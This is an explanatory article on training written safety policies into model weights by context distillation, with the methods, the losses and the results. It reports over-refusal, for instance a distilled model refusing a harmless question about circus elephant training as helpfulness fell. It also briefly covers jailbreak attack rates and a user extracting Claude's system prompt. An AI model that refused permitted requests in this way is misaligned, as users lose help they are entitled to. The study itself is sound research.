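# Context Distillation of Written Safety Policies into Model Weights

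## What it means to train a written policy into a model

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a given text in its prompt as it behaves with the text there. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the name in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using a set of sample conversations as the text. Developers have since applied the idea to written policies, such as rules about which requests a model should refuse, what it should do when a user is in danger, and when it may use a tool. The technique is also called "prompt distillation", and researchers who work on business policies tend to call it "policy internalization". These developers and researchers all want the rules to keep affecting the model's behavior after they are removed from the prompt.

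### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or sometimes a single character. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a prompt, meaning all the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities sum to 1. Software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on all the text before it.

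Instructions work because the probability of each token a model generates depends on the text before it. Putting "Answer in French" at the top of a prompt makes French tokens more likely throughout the response. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect is gone when the next prompt omits it.

The weights persist from one prompt to the next. They are the numbers (billions of them, in most current models) that turn a prompt into probabilities, and only training changes them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example that training should raise the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox". Training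 usually minimizes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61, and at a probability of 0.5 it falls to 0.69.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculation to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, each pairing a request with the answer the developer wants. After enough examples, the model is likely to give that kind of answer without an instruction in the prompt.

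In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to playing chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won but not which move lost the game. Fine-tuning on an expert's answers is more like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but arise in positions that a novice seldom reaches. Some newer methods combine the two by having an expert model grade every token of the learner's own answers.

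### Two places to put a policy

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message in every conversation. Anthropic's apps use one to tell the model, Claude, the current date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt also encourages habits, such as a standard format for code.

A policy text is any written statement of how a model should behave, whether or not it appears in a prompt. OpenAI's published policy text, the Model Spec, contains hard rules that no user or outside developer can override, along with defaults that they can change. It also gives short examples of good and bad answers close to a boundary, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes. Anthropic's policy text, a constitution for Claude, has few absolute prohibitions and mostly sets out considerations to weigh, with the reasons for them.

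Real policy texts run to many pages, so an invented clause will stand in for them here:

> **Clause 12. Medication doses.** When a user asks how much of a medicine to take, give the range in the package leaflet and cite the leaflet. Do not suggest a dose above that range, whatever reason the user gives, because you cannot check the user's weight, age or other medicines. If the user may already have taken too much, put the emergency number first.

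A developer can keep Clause 12 in the system prompt as an in-context policy, or use it to shape the model's weights. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, drew this distinction in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. He said a constitution can serve as instructions, much like a system prompt, but he thought its more important use was in creating and grading training data.

Context distillation is perhaps the most literal way of doing the latter. In its simplest form, which Thinking Machines' *Prompt Distillation* lays out as a recipe, a model with Clause 12 in its prompt answers a large number of questions about medicines. This model is the teacher. The developer then removes the clause from the records, keeping the bare questions and the answers, and fine-tunes a student model to produce those answers to those questions. Teacher and student can be the same model at the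 start, so that the clause is the only difference between them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, write the goal as

$$\mathcal{M}_\theta(q, I, P) \sim \mathcal{M}_\theta(q, I)$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $q$ the user's query, $I$ a general instruction and $P$ the policy. The outputs should match with $P$ and without it.

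The policy has to be removed from the prompt before training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, left the policy in the prompt throughout training and removed it only when they tested the model. Performance was close to random. A plausible reason is that the model can use the policy from the prompt during training, so training does little to store it in the weights.

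### Why developers want this, and what it costs them

The main reason to train a written policy into a model is the policy's length. Wang and colleagues estimate that the policies behind commercial assistants run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical user's query takes 50 to 200. The policy then takes 20 to 250 times as much processing as the query, on every request. The team, partly at Amazon, withholds exact figures because the prompts are proprietary, so the estimate is hard to check. On a synthetic test, Liu and colleagues shortened the prompt by up to 97.3% after training.

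The savings when the model is deployed can be far smaller. *SIRF* (2026) trained a policy into an industrial content moderation model and then cut only redundant wording from the prompt, which made it 13% shorter. Median response time fell by 8.8% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 18.2% with 100. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the score at the strictest operating point fell from 71.3 to 66.9, a drop the paper does not describe as slight.

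Some long prompts are also unnecessary. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted more than 80% of the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, for its newer models and measured no loss on coding evaluations. Much of the deleted text gave rules for situations that the newer models handled well by judgment. This weakens the cost argument for training ordinary product instructions into a model. It is little evidence that a rule like Clause 12 is unnecessary, since removing that rule would not affect coding scores.

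Long policies are also hard for models to follow, even when they are in the prompt. Wang and colleagues wrote policies as decision trees and asked models to apply them to images. When the trees went from two layers of decisions to six, the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 72% to 13%, while that of the much stronger Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 98% to 90%. Developers may therefore hope that training a policy into a model will improve adherence over prompting as well as lower costs.

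A policy in the prompt can also be exposed to users. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* recounts how a user persuaded Claude in May 2025 to reveal its entire 16,739-word system prompt. Anthropic now publishes the core of that prompt, but in September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison got Claude to describe further blocks that were missing from the published page. A policy left out of the prompt cannot leak from it, though a model that has memorized the policy might still recite it.

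But a prompt is easy to change. An editor who wants Clause 12 to cover veterinary medicines can add a sentence, and it applies from the next conversation. If the clause has been trained in, someone has to run the training again and check what else changed. Anyone with access can also read a prompt, but nobody can read Clause 12 from a model's weights. And training is inexact. OpenAI says its models do not fully match the Model Spec because training lags behind revisions of the text, cannot cover every situation, and can produce a model that gives the right outputs for unintended reasons and then goes wrong on something new. OpenAI measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though part of the rise comes from holding older models to rules that OpenAI revised after those models were trained.

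### Measuring the distance from teacher to student

To train a student toward a teacher, or to find out how close it has come, researchers need a number for the difference between two sets of probabilities. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

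With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a user asks for a dose above the leaflet range. The teacher, with Clause 12 in its prompt, refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The student, which has no clause and little training so far, refuses with probability 0.3 and complies with probability 0.7. Forward KL puts the teacher's distribution first and averages over what the teacher does:

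$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79$$

Reverse KL averages over what the student does:

$$0.3 \ln \frac{0.3}{0.9} + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.1} \approx 1.03$$

Reverse KL is larger here because the student puts most of its probability on complying, which the teacher rarely does. If training raises the student's probability of refusing to 0.8, both divergences fall to about 0.04. In practice, the calculation runs over the vocabulary of tokens at each position in the text rather than over whole answers.

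The direction of the KL divergence affects what the student learns. Forward KL becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher does regularly, so minimizing it pushes the student to cover all of the teacher's ways of answering. A small student may not manage that, and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attributes some hallucinations to the overly broad distributions that result. Reverse KL penalizes the student for doing what the teacher would not, and lets it settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering and drop the rest. Fine-tuning on answers the teacher has written amounts to minimizing forward KL, even if nobody computes the divergence.

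Either way, the student is measured against the teacher, which can be wrong. A student that perfectly matched the teacher above would have a divergence of zero and still give an excessive dose one time in ten.

Researchers therefore also count how often a model fails to follow the policy itself. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer the policy forbids, for instance by disguising the request or wrapping it in a fictional story. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial requests that get an unsafe answer. This rate means little alone, because a model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible score. Researchers therefore pair it with over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. Under Clause 12, for example, refusing to give the leaflet's dose for a common painkiller would be over-refusal.

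Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones tend to conflict. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) had models write their own safety guideline, trained the guideline into them, and then removed the written version. More fine-tuning made the models safer but eventually increased over-refusal, mostly on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Two automated attacks that tailor prompts to each target still had success rates between 28% and 58% against the best trained model in each setting.

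### Behavior, reasoning and knowledge of the text

"The model has learned Clause 12" could mean that its answers comply with the clause. When a user asks for a dose, the model gives the range in the leaflet, names the leaflet, and refuses to go beyond that. Divergence from the teacher and attack success rates both measure this behavior.

It could also mean that the model reaches those answers for the clause's reasons. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before answering, which researchers can examine. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) prints part of a trace from the company's o1 model, produced after a user sent an improper request in a simple cipher. In the trace, the model decodes the request, checks it against OpenAI's policy and writes that the cipher looks like an attempt to get around the rules. It then refuses. For Clause 12, the model would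 write in its trace that it cannot check the user's weight or other medicines.

Or it could mean that the model knows the text. When asked, the model could then state what the clause requires, and perhaps even that it is clause 12.

Each of these can be present without the others. A student trained only on the teacher's final answers gets thousands of leaflet ranges and refusals, none of which gives the clause's number or the full reason for it. OpenAI makes this complaint about earlier methods that used written principles only to produce training labels, saying that knowledge of the specifications was "lost to the model". OpenAI was promoting its own alternative, but the point holds for any training set that leaves out the text and the reasons. A model could also recite Clause 12 word for word and then give way to a user who pleads.

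Whether a student model learns the reason behind a clause or only the surface pattern should matter most for requests outside the training set. If a user asks about the dose of a human painkiller for a dog, a student that learned only the surface pattern might refuse, as it would anything that mentions milligrams, or might repeat the human leaflet. A student that learned the reason has at least some basis for noticing that the leaflet does not apply to dogs.

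Liu and colleagues test separately whether a model can answer questions about a policy and whether it can carry out the tasks the policy governs. They also train the model to recall the policy. They replace the policy text in the prompt with a short identifying code, rather than deleting it entirely, so that the code cues the model to retrieve the right rules.

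## The original method: matching a prompted model's predictions

In 2021 Anthropic's language models were plain pretrained models, which continued whatever text they received. Askell and colleagues could make them behave like an assistant by starting the prompt with a long set of sample conversations, but these filled about four-fifths of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once (8,192 tokens for these models). The team wanted the same behavior without the prompt. A small counting experiment shows why the obvious approach, fine-tuning the model on the conversations, gives a different result from putting them in the prompt.

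### Conditioning on a text and fine-tuning on it

A language model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number, and then to 65. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on that list and tests it without the list in the prompt, on a sequence that starts at 64, the model gives 64 a low probability. Its predictions improve only as the count continues. Askell and colleagues found that more fine-tuning made their models very confident about counting, but the models never learned that the first few numbers should be 64, 65 and so on.

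Fine-tuning on a text $C$ makes the model more likely to produce text like $C$. In the paper's notation, it moves $P(X)$, the model's distribution over text $X$, toward $C$. Prompting with $C$ instead gives $P(X \mid C)$, the distribution over what comes after $C$. A model fine-tuned on Clause 12 would therefore get better at writing sentences such as "Do not suggest a dose above that range", but it might not get better at answering a question about ibuprofen as the clause requires.

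Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar gap in a much newer model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one test, the training sentences gave a fictional celebrity's name and then a description, and the model had to pick the right name from the description. The model was almost always right when all the sentences were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it tended to choose names that had come at the end of sentences in training. The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge, and some inferences were hard with either method.

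Lampinen and colleagues also put the training set in a model's prompt and had the model write out what followed from it. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, and in many tests the fine-tuned model then did better than the prompted one. Context distillation likewise trains a model on outputs produced with the text in the prompt.

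### The loss and the training data

Askell and colleagues trained the student to minimize

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

$p_0$ is the original model, which stays fixed and acts as the teacher, $C$ is the prompt, and $p_\theta$ is the student, which gets no prompt. The teacher's distribution comes first, so this is forward KL. $X$ is human-written text from a large existing corpus. The teacher predicts each next token of this text, and the student learns to make the same predictions, whereas in the recipe from Thinking Machines the teacher writes answers.

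The procedure had four steps:

1. Take a passage of text. Half the passages came from ordinary pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The team laid out the Stack Exchange passages as conversations, with the answer in the assistant's turn.
2. Put the prompt in front of the passage, followed by a label that opens a new human turn. The prompt left room for about 1,500 tokens of passage.
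3. Run the 52-billion-parameter model over the whole text once. At each token of the passage, store the 50 most probable next tokens and the logarithms of their probabilities.
4. Remove the prompt and fine-tune a student on the bare passage, with the stored probabilities as its target.

The student learns to match the teacher's prediction for each word, not the word that actually comes next. If a Stack Exchange answer is curt, the student learns to match what the teacher predicts at each word with 14 polite conversations in its prompt, so it doesn't simply learn to be curt.

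Storing only 50 probabilities saves a lot of space, because the vocabulary had 65,536 tokens. The team put all the other tokens into a 51st category, so the loss at each position was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} + p_{\text{rest}} \ln \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{q_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $i$, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ and $q_{\text{rest}}$ are what each has left over. The student has to match the total for the unlisted tokens, but the loss ignores how it divides that total among them.

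The training was short. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the same method at Anthropic a few months later with 350 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the 400 billion used to pretrain the 2021 models. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, started at a twentieth of its pretraining value and fell to zero.

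Askell and colleagues trained students of every size they had, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, all from the 52-billion-parameter teacher. The largest student started out identical to its teacher but without the prompt, and Bai and colleagues report that its loss fell to very low values. The smaller students also learned from a much bigger model, so their gains can't all be credited to the prompt.

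The prompt consists mostly of example conversations, and only its opening paragraph resembles a written rule. Two members of the team wrote the 4,600-word text quickly, before they had any evaluations to tune it to. The full version, which jareddk posted on GitHub, opens by describing the assistant as polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". It then gives 14 conversations on subjects such as salting pasta water and flattening a Python dictionary. In one, a user has had a tingling hand for three weeks, and the assistant goes through a list of emergency symptoms before suggesting an urgent care appointment.

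### How close the distilled models came

Askell and colleagues compared prompted and distilled models on toxicity by giving each model 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scoring the continuations with an automated detector. Without prompting or distillation, larger models produced more toxic text. Both methods reduced toxicity. They did about equally well on harmless openings, and on toxic ones distillation was close to prompting for models with about 12 billion parameters or more.

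This is good evidence that the distilled model resembled the prompted one. It is weaker evidence that either was much less toxic than the plain model, because the plain model got only the opening, while the other two got the opening inside a request to complete it with "something non-toxic".

On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, prompting and distillation both lowered accuracy slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. Changing the punctuation and spacing of the test passages affected accuracy much more.

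The team also hired contractors to chat with pairs of models and pick the more helpful and honest reply. They preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the team calls weak evidence that distillation lost something. The real loss could be larger, because these raters were not very discerning. They preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time, though the team did not believe the two were equally capable. Against the fully prompted model, a model prompted with just one sample conversation won 44% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 47% at 52 billion. The distilled model won 46% at both sizes, so these raters liked a model distilled from 14 conversations about as much as one prompted with a single conversation.

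The most important result for written policies is that the prompt improved scores on a harmlessness test, even though none of its 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. In the closest one, a user demands to know whether women should be housewives, and the assistant declines to give a "right answer" before setting out the United Nations' position on women's rights. The test measured whether the model favored the better answer in each of about 50 pairs, and larger models did better. Askell and colleagues saw the improvement as a form of generalization. The models had apparently inferred from the examples what sort of assistant they were supposed to be, including that it avoids doing harm.

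Later red teaming weakened this inference. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models. Models with the 14-conversation prompt were not significantly harder to attack than models with a single sample conversation. Ganguli and colleagues call this inconsistent with the 2021 results and suggest that fixed test prompts are less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. A student model trained to match the prompted model would probably not have done better.

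On the team's tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, distillation beat fine-tuning on the text of the 14 conversations. But most of that advantage disappeared once the team put two short conversations in front of each test question, which complicates the case against fine-tuning on the prompt. The counting experiment suggests why the advantage shrank. A model fine-tuned on the list from 1 to 63 counts well once it has seen a few numbers, and a model fine-tuned on polite conversations probably behaves well once it has seen a couple of them. If so, much of distillation's advantage was that the model behaved this way without a cue.

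Anthropic used the distilled models mainly as a starting point. Bai and colleagues, who call the 2021 work "step zero", began reinforcement learning from them so that human ratings could improve a model that already acted like an assistant.

### From one prompt to many kinds of context

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley turned this way of saving on prompt length into a general way of teaching a model. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, describe any context distillation by four choices, which Clause 12 can illustrate:

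- **A source of inputs.** For Clause 12 this would be a supply of questions about medicines. In most of their experiments the model generated the inputs itself from a few examples, so nobody had to collect or label them.
- **A teacher template.** This turns each input into the teacher's prompt, for example by adding the clause and a request to reason step by step.
- **A student template.** This produces the student's prompt, which might be the bare question or the question with a brief instruction.
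- **An answer extractor.** This selects the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn, such as the final answer without the reasoning.

The teacher then answers each input, and training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\big[\log P_\theta\big(f(y) \mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\big]$$

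where $x$ is an input from the source $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the teacher's output, $f$ is the extractor and each $T$ is a template. In words, the student should give a high probability to the answers that the teacher reached with more help. Snell and colleagues describe the 2021 method as a special case in which the student gets the bare input and the extractor keeps everything. There is a further difference, because the Berkeley teacher writes the training answers and Anthropic's only made predictions about existing text.

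At each position, Snell and colleagues drew 100 tokens from the teacher and used their frequencies as the training target. Training on the sampled answers alone would have given only one token per position, which is a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities, and storing the full distribution would have taken too much memory. Most runs used only 4,096 examples.

The table gives their main results. The last column, retention, is the share of the teacher's advantage that the student kept, calculated here from the scores.

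| What the teacher had in its prompt | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (Rouge-L) | 43.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 | 75% |
| Instructions identified by a code, after reassignment (% correct) | 81 | 49 | 70 | 66% |
| 4 worked examples of database queries (% exact match) | 27.7 | 0.3 | 22.1 | 80% |
| 8 worked examples of database queries (% exact match) | 28.2 | 0.3 | 27.9 | 99% |
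| Written working for 8-digit addition (% correct) | 93 | 0 | 95 | 102% |

The experiment with task instructions is the closest to distilling a policy. The teacher saw a description of a task, two good answers and two bad ones, while the student saw only the input. The student kept three-quarters of the gain in Rouge-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and processed about one-eleventh as many tokens. Its starting score was very low, however, because it couldn't tell what to do with the input. Some of the gain may have come from learning which task went with which sort of input, which is much easier than learning to follow a detailed instruction.

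The experiment on overwriting old instructions shows that this happens. Snell and colleagues assigned a code, such as "[0]", to each of four classification tasks and trained a student to perform the matching task when it saw the code. They then shuffled the codes among the tasks and trained the student again. If it had learned the new assignments, it should do each task well with the right code and badly with the wrong one.

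When each code appeared in training only with inputs from its own task, the student scored 68% with the right code and 61% with the wrong one, because its predictions depended mostly on the input rather than the code. When the researchers paired every code with inputs from all four tasks, the scores were 70% and 16%.

So a second round of distillation can replace an instruction that the first round put in. A developer who revises Clause 12 of a policy could therefore train the revision over the original. The training questions would have to include some that the student can only answer correctly by following the new rule, or it may learn a shortcut. But the test used only four simple tasks and left the code in the prompt, whereas a student with a revised policy may have no cue for which version applies.

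In another experiment, Snell and colleagues removed from the student's prompt only the explanations of why each sample answer was good or bad. Across ten tasks, the student tended to gain more where the explanations had helped the teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75. They had deliberately picked five tasks where explanations made a large difference and five where they did not, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be in a random set. Still, the result suggests that explaining a rule in the teacher's prompt can improve the student if the teacher uses the explanation.

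In the addition experiment, the teacher wrote out its working, called a scratchpad, before giving a sum. The answer extractor discarded the working, and the student learned to give the answer directly. Its accuracy on sums of up to eight digits rose from 0% to 95%. Two other ways of training on the same scratchpads reached 72% and 61%. In a larger model the effect was much weaker, with accuracy rising from 1% to 17%. A developer could do the same with a policy by letting the teacher reason at length about Clause 12 and training the student only on the reply. The student would then need less computation to answer, but it would not be trained on the reasoning.

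Like the counting example, the database experiment addressed whether to fine-tune on a text or distill its effect. The text was a handful of English questions paired with queries in the database language SQL. Fine-tuning directly on eight pairs gave 18.9% exact matches, compared with 27.9% for distillation, even though the researchers reported the direct run at its best-scoring point. However, the comparison was unequal because distillation used many more generated questions and far more computation.

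Snell and colleagues also distilled eight examples that could not all fit in the context window at once, by showing the teacher a different set of four each time. Accuracy rose only from 14.2% to 16.2%, but the approach could in principle train a model on a policy too long to fit in any prompt.

A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes. In an appendix, Snell and colleagues used prompts to change single facts, such as where something is located, and told the teacher to leave unrelated facts alone. The distilled student learned the new facts at least as well as the teacher, but it did worse on unrelated ones. The original model preferred the correct answer on 80% of the unrelated facts they checked, the prompted teacher on 58%, and the student on 48%.

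### What later work set out to fix

The training text chosen in 2021 suits some prompts better than others. A friendly, careful tone can affect almost any sentence, so a model can learn it from general web text. Clause 12 applies to a tiny share of what people write. A teacher with the clause in its prompt would predict the next word of a football report much as it would without the clause, so the student would learn almost nothing from that passage. Generating questions on the policy's own subject, as Snell and colleagues' method allows, solves part of this problem, but the developer then has to think of the right questions.

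Researchers also began using a simpler method, fine-tuning a student on the prompted teacher's answers. Meta did this with safety prompts for its Llama 2 models. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. On one set of risky questions, this method reduced a harm score from 6.28 to 3.58 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 6.05 to 0.04 for the 13-billion-parameter model (the score can be negative).

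Their own method did better, at 1.92 and −1.11. It generated a second answer to each question under a prompt that permitted any content, and trained the model to prefer the answer given under the safety prompt. Plain context distillation trains the student only on what the prompted teacher would do, with no examples of what to avoid.

Both early methods also train the student on text fixed in advance, written by either people or the teacher. In use, the student continues its own text, and *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that it can then reach partial answers that the teacher would rarely produce and that its training never covered. For example, a student might begin a reply with "Since you're in a lot of pain, you could". If the teacher never starts that way, none of its answers show how to get from there back to the dose in the leaflet. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.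 Ye and colleagues cite it, along with the drawbacks of forward KL, as their reason for training on the student's own answers and using reverse KL.

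## Training on the model's own answers

A student trains on text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues text it wrote itself. This mismatch, called exposure bias, gets worse as answers get longer. Suppose a student trained on Clause 12 has a 2% chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would. After 10 tokens, 18% of its answers will contain text its training didn't cover, and after 50 tokens, 64% will.

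On-policy training deals with this by having the student write the training answers. *Instruct, Not Answer* sets the two losses side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid c, x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

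Here $x$ is the request, $c$ is the text that only the teacher sees, $y$ is an answer, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The two cases differ only in which model writes $y$. In both, the teacher provides its probabilities for the next token at each point in $y$.

### On-policy context distillation, step by step

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, published on-policy context distillation in February 2026. With Clause 12 as the text, it would go like this:

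1. Take a batch of requests, such as "My back is killing me. How many ibuprofen can I take at once?"
2. The student answers each request without seeing the clause. Early in training it might write, "Since you're in a lot of pain, you could take an extra tablet."
3. The teacher gets the clause, the request and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At every position it computes the probability it would give to each possible next token. After "you could" it might favor "ask", as in asking a pharmacist, over "take".
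4. At every position, compute the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. To save memory, the sum covers only the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely.
5. Average over the whole answer and adjust the student's weights to reduce the result. The updated student then answers the next batch.

In symbols, this is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}$ with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$ in place of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$ at each position. Training lowers the student's probability for a token when that probability is high and the teacher's is low, and raises it when the teacher's probability is higher than the student's.

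Training took only 50 steps of 128 requests each. But the student has to write new answers throughout, whereas off-policy training can reuse one set of teacher answers.

The teacher stays frozen by default. When Ye and colleagues instead let the teacher share the student's weights, so that both changed together, training became unstable. On a medical test, the student reached 50.0% accuracy with the changing teacher and 56.8% with the frozen one. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the figures were 18.8% and 53.9%.

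### Results with a safety prompt

One of the texts that Ye and colleagues distilled was a "safety" system prompt for a classification task. The model read a short statement, classified whether it was offensive or hate speech, and explained why. The prompt included instructions to separate fact from opinion and to watch for sarcasm. The task involved no dangerous requests, so these results don't show whether a student learns to refuse them.

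| Accuracy on 500 test questions (%) | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy training scored slightly higher on two models and tied on the third. The 2.4-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B amounts to 12 questions. Ye and colleagues also averaged the scores of the three saved versions of each student that did best on the test, which favors a method whose accuracy fluctuates during training. The 30.7% for Llama-3.2-3B is below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, so some of its large gain may just come from learning the answer format.

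Both kinds of student beat the model that still had the prompt. In a follow-up from the same group, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the extra training questions, which the prompted teacher could not learn from. Their students also overtook prompted models at text-based games, where the team always used the final version, so picking the best versions can't fully explain the result. It still isn't obvious why more questions without correct answers would help. Perhaps training on many of them averages out the teacher's random mistakes.

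On-policy training also did less damage to the model's other abilities. When a 3-billion-parameter student learned the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, its accuracy on medical questions held steady with on-policy training but ended up about 4 points lower with off-policy training.

These comparisons change two things at once. The off-policy students learned from the teacher's answers with forward KL, and the on-policy students learned from their own answers with reverse KL. *Instruct, Not Answer* offers a cleaner test because it uses forward KL for both. Its task is translating English statements into formal logic, which a program then checks. The on-policy students had higher average accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, for example 79.8% against 73.5% on one dataset. So who writes the answers seems to matter even when the direction of the divergence is the same.

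*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for resistance to harmful requests, though the teacher model had learned safety in pretraining and needed no policy in its prompt. On-policy distillation brought an ordinary student closest to that teacher. Off-policy distillation could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

### Two students and two directions of KL

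The direction of the divergence matters most when a policy allows more than one good answer. Suppose a user in severe pain asks for a dose above the leaflet range. The teacher, with the policy in its prompt, refuses half the time. Almost as often it gives safe partial help, such as the leaflet range and the suggestion to call a pharmacist. Very occasionally it complies. Two imperfect students might compare with it as follows:

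| | Refuses | Safe partial help | Complies | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.57 |

Forward KL is lower for student A, which gives the dangerous dose four times in ten. It penalizes B heavily for rarely giving the partial help that the teacher often gives. That term alone contributes $0.48 \ln(0.48/0.02) \approx 1.53$, though the other terms bring the total down. Reverse KL is lower for student B. It penalizes A heavily for complying, which contributes $0.40 \ln(0.40/0.02) \approx 1.20$, and penalizes B very little for rarely giving partial help.

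Anyone worried mainly about harm would choose student B. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses reverse KL because the student should avoid answers that break the policy but doesn't need to cover every plausible answer. However, student B is worse for the user with back pain and for a developer whose policy calls for the leaflet range.

Something like student B has appeared in practice. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on its own answers with reverse KL. The teacher had a written safety constitution in its prompt. A judge compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. On one test, the win rate for safety rose from 50% to 65%, but the win rate for helpfulness fell from 50% to 25%. When asked how trainers prepare elephants for circus acts, the original model described the methods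 and called them abusive. The trained model refused, called such elephant training harmful and offered to talk about elephant welfare.

The teacher already gave shorter and less varied answers when the constitution was in its prompt, and reverse KL exaggerated this in the student. The student's answers shared very few words with the constitution, so it wasn't simply copying the text.

Wen and colleagues tried adding some forward KL at the positions where the teacher's probabilities were most spread out. Helpfulness recovered to 46%, but safety fell back to 51%, which is hardly better than no training. They had more success when they first fine-tuned the teacher on a mixture of constitution-guided answers and fuller ordinary ones, then distilled on-policy. They report that this improved both safety and helpfulness over the other methods they compared, on three models.

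### Refusals and the safety tax

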